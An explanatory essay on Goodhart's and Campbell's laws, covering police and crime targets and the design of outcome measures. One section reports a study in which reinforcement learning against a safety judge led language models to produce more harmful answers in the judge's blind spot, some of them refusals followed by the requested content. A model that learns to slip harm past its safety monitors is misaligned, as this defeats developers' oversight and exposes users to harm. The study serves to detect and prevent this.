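A company that has to meet a common standard for its safeguards has a reason to meet it as cheaply as possible, even if the safeguards become no harder for attackers to break. Any measure tied to rewards or penalties has this weakness. The economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell each described it in the 1970s, in what are now called Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

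### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart describes the origin of his law. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by limiting the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was usually worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that a relationship seen in past data tends to break down once officials try to use it for control.

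He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation. The oil crisis of 1973–74 could explain why the relationships weakened in general, but not why the ones used as targets weakened most. Regression to the mean could explain some of that. A bank that picks the steadiest of several relationships will often pick one that was steady partly by chance, and that relationship would probably have become less steady even if the bank had never used it as a target.

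The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is stronger than the original, which described only a tendency. Goodhart also pointed out that officials who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation by the people they supervise.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor.

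Judging American police departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved, corrupted the rate and distorted police work. Some officers inflated the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Campbell also cites Jerome Skolnick's research on burglars who received lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of them confessed to crimes they had not committed. This distorted police work because burglars could get shorter sentences by helping the police raise their clearance rate.

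Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his better examples compares election results with census figures in Chicago. People trusted the census more, even though it had few safeguards and elections had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while census figures had until recently decided very little.

### Rewarding only the work that can be measured

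Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* how rewards can distort work even if nobody cheats. Suppose a police officer can spend effort on minor cases, a, or on a long fraud investigation, b:

value to the public = 0.2a + b

cost of effort to the officer = (a² + b²)/2

The department can count only minor cases, so it pays a reward of r for each unit of a. The officer chooses a and b to make ra − (a² + b²)/2 as large as possible. At the margin, an extra unit of a earns r and adds a to the burden of effort, so the officer stops at a = r. Work on the fraud investigation takes effort and earns nothing, so b = 0.

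| Reward | Minor cases (a) | Fraud work (b) | Value | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Best possible effort | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No reward, however large, leads the officer to do any fraud work. The best reward achieves only 0.02 of a possible 0.52. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 1.0 multiplies the department's case count by five, but the burden of the officer's extra effort outweighs its benefit.

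Here the reward does not reduce fraud work, because an officer who responds only to rewards would never have done any. But many people willingly do some work without a reward. Suppose the officer is happy to do one unit of work for a flat salary and doesn't mind which kind, so the cost of effort is (a + b − 1)²/2. Without a reward, the department can ask for one unit of fraud work and get a value of 1. With a reward of 0.5 for minor cases, the officer does 1.5 units of those and no fraud work, and the value falls to 0.3. The reward would have to reach 4 to bring the value back to 1. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus when important work is hard to measure.

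George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) examines what makes a measure suitable for rewards. A measure can track value closely for years and still be a bad target if the actions that raise the measure don't also raise the value. In the first version of the example, a crude measure that counted both kinds of work equally would achieve 0.36 of the possible 0.52. It would still encourage too many minor cases, but it would be far better than a precise count of minor cases alone.

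### Offences brought to justice

In 2002 the British government set a target for the police and other agencies in England and Wales to increase the number of "offences brought to justice" from 1.025 million to 1.25 million a year by 2007/08. They reached 1.434 million in the year to June 2007, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a British charity. The total included fixed-penalty notices and reprimands as well as court cases, so a reprimand for a playground fight counted as much as a conviction for rape.

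In CYP Now's *Are police picking on young people to meet targets*, the criminologist Tim Bateman, then at the crime-reduction charity Nacro, explained how a target is likely to affect policing. The police cannot improve their figures with cases they would have prosecuted anyway, so they have to take formal action in cases where they might otherwise have given an informal warning. These mostly involve minor offences and people with no record, especially children.

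The figures fit this explanation. Nacro's analysis, reported in CYP Now's *Government targets criminalise young people*, found that recorded low-level offences by young people rose 38.9% between 2003 and 2006, while serious ones rose 19%. The number of young people entering the justice system for the first time peaked at 110,826 in 2007. The target may not explain the whole increase, since the rise in serious offences suggests that either offending or recording was increasing more generally. A later review, quoted by the criminal justice writer Russell Webster, concluded that changes in police activity, mainly in response to the target, were an important contributor to the rise in first-time entrants.

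In CYP Now's *Government defends justice target despite service criticism*, the criminal justice minister, Baroness Scotland, defended the target as a success and said it was not to blame for the number of young people arrested for minor crimes. The target was a success by its own count, but that count did not measure whether the extra sanctions had made anyone safer.

Rod Morgan, a former chairman of the Youth Justice Board, had accused the police of picking "low-hanging fruit". He told the New Law Journal that by 2006–07 people generally recognised the problem and were increasingly resisting it, and that the number of children drawn into the system had grown by only 2%. The government dropped its detection targets in 2008. Bateman said in CYP Now's *Number of first-time young offenders fell by a quarter in 2012* that this had contributed to the later fall in first-time entrants. The timing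 supports him, although resistance had started before the government dropped the targets.

Other agencies' targets conflicted with the police target. An article from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies noted that local youth offending teams were supposed to reduce the number of first-time entrants, while the police had a reason to increase it. The Youth Justice Board had to cut the number of children in custody by 10% in three years, but it rose by 10%. The police could meet their target by issuing more sanctions, but the board did not control whom the courts sent to custody.

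### Manipulating outcomes

Replacing arrest targets with crime-rate targets does not prevent manipulation if the police also record the crimes. In April 2014 the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee reported in *Caught Red-Handed* strong evidence that police in England and Wales were under-recording crime, including sexual offences. The committee blamed numerical targets for giving police an incentive to misrecord crime, and wanted them to stop using targets based on recorded crime. The statistics regulator had already withdrawn its quality mark from the recorded crime figures that January.

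Later that year the police inspectorate estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, and 26% of sexual offences. The inspectors also found poor supervision and officers who did not know the rules, so these percentages do not measure cheating. But a victim whose report goes unrecorded for any reason may never get an investigation.

New York has had similar problems. Since 1994 its police commanders have had to answer for their precincts' crime figures at regular meetings, under a system called CompStat. John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers ranked captain or above, and more than 100 of the nearly 500 who replied said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports. Officers who had served under CompStat also described more pressure to reduce the figures than those who retired earlier. In a second survey in 2012, a much larger group of retired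 officers of all ranks gave similar accounts.

Retired officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and several could have described the same incident. The surveys are good evidence that manipulation happened, but they can't show how many reports were changed. Homicides, which are hard to reclassify, also fell steeply in New York, so much of the city's fall in crime was probably real.

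The dispute over crime recording in Washington raised the same problem. In each city, the best check is a source the police do not control, such as a victim survey or hospital records.

### Training an AI model against a safety judge

AI developers can create this problem even when nobody is trying to manipulate a measure. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, an automated judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge mistakes some harmful answers for safe ones, training may teach the model to produce more of those harmful answers.

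Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested this with a commercial judge called Jev, which estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Developers can send answers to a second judge when Jev is less than 93% confident, but harmful answers that Jev confidently rates safe never get this second check. On a set of responses labelled by people, Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful responses (11%) safe, and never confidently rated a harmless response harmful.

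The researchers then used Jev's scores to train two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen. Another judge, Qwen3Guard, scored the same answers for measurement only, which let the researchers distinguish two changes that can look alike. In the first, total harm falls, but a larger share of what remains is in the blind spot because training removes visible harm faster. In the second, which the researchers call escape, the amount of harm inside the blind spot grows.

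The table compares the first 50 training steps with the second half of training for three Llama runs. The percentages in the first three columns are shares of all answers to harmful prompts.

| Reward | All harmful answers | Outside the blind spot | Inside the blind spot | Blind spot's share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 8.8% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 0.5% | 14% → 18% |
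| Pass or fail, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.7% → 12.6% | 2.4% → 3.9% | 14% → 24% |
| Pass or fail, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 17.5% → 8.7% | 2.0% → 3.7% | 10% → 30% |

With the probability as the reward, harm inside the blind spot fell by almost two-thirds. It fell in all 11 of these runs, although the fall was statistically significant in only seven. The blind spot's share of the remaining harm rose only because other harm fell even faster, so anyone who tracked the share alone would have mistaken this improvement for escape.

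The pass-or-fail reward used the same judge but gave full marks to any answer with less than a 50% estimated chance of being harmful. An answer rated 40% likely to be harmful scored as well as one rated 1%. In the second of these runs, total harm fell by more than a third while harm inside the blind spot almost doubled. The share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 28.7% to 16.7%, so a developer who checked only that test would have accepted the reward.

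The size of these effects is uncertain because Qwen3Guard makes mistakes too. Two people reviewed 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and in their final labels only 13% were harmful. The reviewers often disagreed with each other. They also reviewed only runs that used the probability, so the evidence for escape under the pass-or-fail reward comes only from AI judges. The same increase did appear in both runs when gpt-oss was used as a second measuring judge.

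A second judge was even more useful when WildGuard, an open model, replaced Jev. Qwen3Guard detected little change inside WildGuard's blind spot, but gpt-oss found that harm there rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers in one run. Most of these answers began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Another safety model, Llama-Guard-3, missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. If the two made mistakes independently, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three of them.

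The experiment also produced a problem similar to the police officer's neglect of fraud work. When the reward for ordinary prompts only discouraged refusals, the trained Llama models gave less helpful answers than the original, winning 23% and 34% of comparisons with it. Adding a score for helpfulness raised these figures to 59% and 53%, and the models remained at least as hard to attack. The added score also helped Qwen, but not enough to match the original Qwen model.

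Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't know in advance when further training on an imperfect measure will start to do harm, so there should be a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that developers can sometimes detect the harm during training. But they need a measure that the training has not already made unreliable, and the WildGuard runs show how easily a developer could choose the wrong one. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, describe attempts to separate cases where optimising a proxy helps the true goal from cases where it harms it. The two kinds of reward in the Jev experiment are small examples of these two cases.

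### How to select the measures

A programme's managers can avoid many of these problems by making a few decisions before it starts:

1. State the harm the programme should reduce, who suffers it and over what period.
2. Pair each effort measure with an outcome measure and an estimate of the violations that go undetected.
3. Give the job of collecting the outcome to someone whose pay or reputation does not depend on it.
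4. Fix the baseline, the date of the evaluation and the rule for deciding what happens next.
5. Record a forecast of the outcome with the programme and another without it.

Stating the harm first makes it easier to notice when a convenient count has replaced a measure of that harm. The World Economic Forum's *Making a Difference* (2024) sorts online safety metrics into measures of impact on people, risk of harm, and process. It notes that the figures platforms publish mostly describe their own moderation, such as removals and appeals. A list of ten such figures may look thorough but include no outcome measures.

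Using several measures makes manipulation harder, because an officer who downgrades a robbery can't also change the victim's answer to a survey. Campbell thought that several imperfect indicators would help, although he noted that another researcher doubted it. Indicators help most when they come from different sources, since three crime rates calculated from the same police reports would share any errors in those reports.

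An outside collector also makes it more likely that someone will notice manipulation. In Texarkana, in the southern United States, companies earned money for raising pupils' test scores, and an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to the final test. But outsiders need reliable access to data. The Australian Institute of Criminology used a planning form that records who holds each set of data, how often they collect it, what it costs and what its limitations are. Completing such a form before a programme starts would show whether data on the chosen outcome will be available on the evaluation date.

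Managers need to set the baseline early because they can manipulate that too. Campbell mentions rumours of schools giving the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Others reportedly taught only the lowest-scoring pupils, whose scores would tend to rise anyway through regression to the mean.

If people outside the programme can manipulate a measure, its designers should plan for that. Fraudsters, for example, will change whatever behaviour a screening model relies on. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, propose choosing a prediction rule by how well it would work after people had adapted to it. Their method assumes that the designer knows what it costs people to manipulate each input. A company may be able to estimate that cost for opening a new account, but probably not for every trick a fraudster might try.

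Forecasts help limit exaggeration. Campbell described an "overadvocacy trap", in which supporters have to promise so much to get a programme approved that even a good one disappoints. He wanted supporters to stress how serious the problem was and admit that the first solution might fail. Critics replied that staff would work half-heartedly on a programme their leaders doubted. That may be true if leaders voice their doubts in a speech to staff, but managers can be enthusiastic in public and still record a realistic forecast.

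### Reading effort and harm together

Once the results arrive, each combination of effort and harm has at least two plausible explanations.

| | Harm falls | Harm rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort rises** | The extra effort worked, or harm was falling anyway | Violations grew faster than enforcement, or enforcement missed its target or did damage |
| **Effort falls** | Deterrence left fewer violations to catch, or the harm never depended on the programme | The programme did too little, or violators learned to avoid it |

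When arrests and harm both fall, an estimate of undetected violations often helps to explain why. If police are detecting a larger share of violations, deterrence is a good explanation. If that share has also fallen, arrests probably fell because police are catching less, and harm probably fell for some other reason.

It also helps to separate work done from violations found. If inspectors make as many visits as last year but find half as many violations, employers may have become more careful or learned to hide violations. If visits have also halved, the drop in violations found is very weak evidence about safety.

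### A fraud-screening programme

Suppose an AI company plans new software to detect people using its chatbot for fraud. About 0.020% of conversations currently involve attempted fraud, and the company expects the software to reduce this to 0.012%. It plans to have independent reviewers label a random sample of conversations before the software launches and another sample six months after launch.

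| Conversations in each sample | Expected cases before | Expected cases after |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 120 |

The company can't reliably tell success from failure with the smaller samples. If prevalence stayed at 0.016%, two samples of 100,000 would still differ by eight or more cases nearly one time in five. If the programme worked as planned, the company would have only about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result. Two samples of a million would almost never differ by 80 cases by chance. Samples of about 400,000 would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the expected fall.

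Sample size also affects how often the decision rule leads to a mistake. Suppose the company will keep the programme only if measured prevalence is below 0.016%, halfway between 0.012% and 0.020%. With a sample of 100,000, about one time in six it would abandon a programme that had cut prevalence to 0.012%, and about as often it would keep one that had left prevalence at 0.020%. With a sample of a million, it would make either mistake less than 1% of the time.

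These calculations leave out reviewers' labelling mistakes, which the company would also have to correct for.

Prevalence is also only a proxy for victims' financial losses, which might not fall if fraudsters moved to another company's chatbot. The company should therefore also look for evidence of losses, even if that evidence is less precise.

### Two forecast questions

The company could ask forecasters to predict either its effort or its outcome. A question on effort might be:

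*Will the company report banning more than 40,000 accounts for fraud in June 2027?*

A question on the outcome needs more detail:

*Will independent reviewers estimate that fewer than 0.016% of the company's conversations in June 2027 involved attempted fraud, using a random sample of at least one million and the definition published on 1 January 2027?*

The second question should resolve as "no" if the company doesn't publish the estimate. If missing data cancelled the question, the company could avoid a bad result by withholding the estimate.

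Suppose the company has 500 million conversations a month, of which 100,000 are fraudulent. Before the programme, it catches 40% of these and bans one account for each, or 40,000 accounts a month. The table shows how each question would resolve under four possible outcomes.

| What happens by June 2027 | Fraudulent conversations | Share caught | Bans | More than 40,000 bans? | Prevalence | Below 0.016%? |
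|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme deters fraudsters | 60,000 | 50% | 30,000 | No | 0.012% | Yes |
| Banned fraudsters open new accounts | 100,000 | 60% | 60,000 | Yes | 0.020% | No |
| Fraud doubles and the programme does nothing | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 | Yes | 0.040% | No |
| Fraud falls for an unrelated reason | 60,000 | 40% | 24,000 | No | 0.012% | Yes |

The question on bans resolves "no" when the programme succeeds and "yes" in two cases where it fails. A forecaster could predict the number of bans perfectly without knowing whether the programme would reduce fraud. Only the question on prevalence tests the programme, because the company's prediction would be wrong if fraud stayed as common as before.

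The last row shows that a "yes" on prevalence doesn't prove the programme succeeded, so forecasters should also estimate what prevalence would be without the programme, before anyone knows the result. If they expect 0.019% without it and reviewers find 0.012%, the programme probably helped, but if they expect 0.013%, it probably made little difference.

The company could test this more directly by using the new software on a randomly chosen half of its accounts. Banned fraudsters might then open new accounts in the other half, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. The company should therefore also check whether prevalence falls across all accounts.
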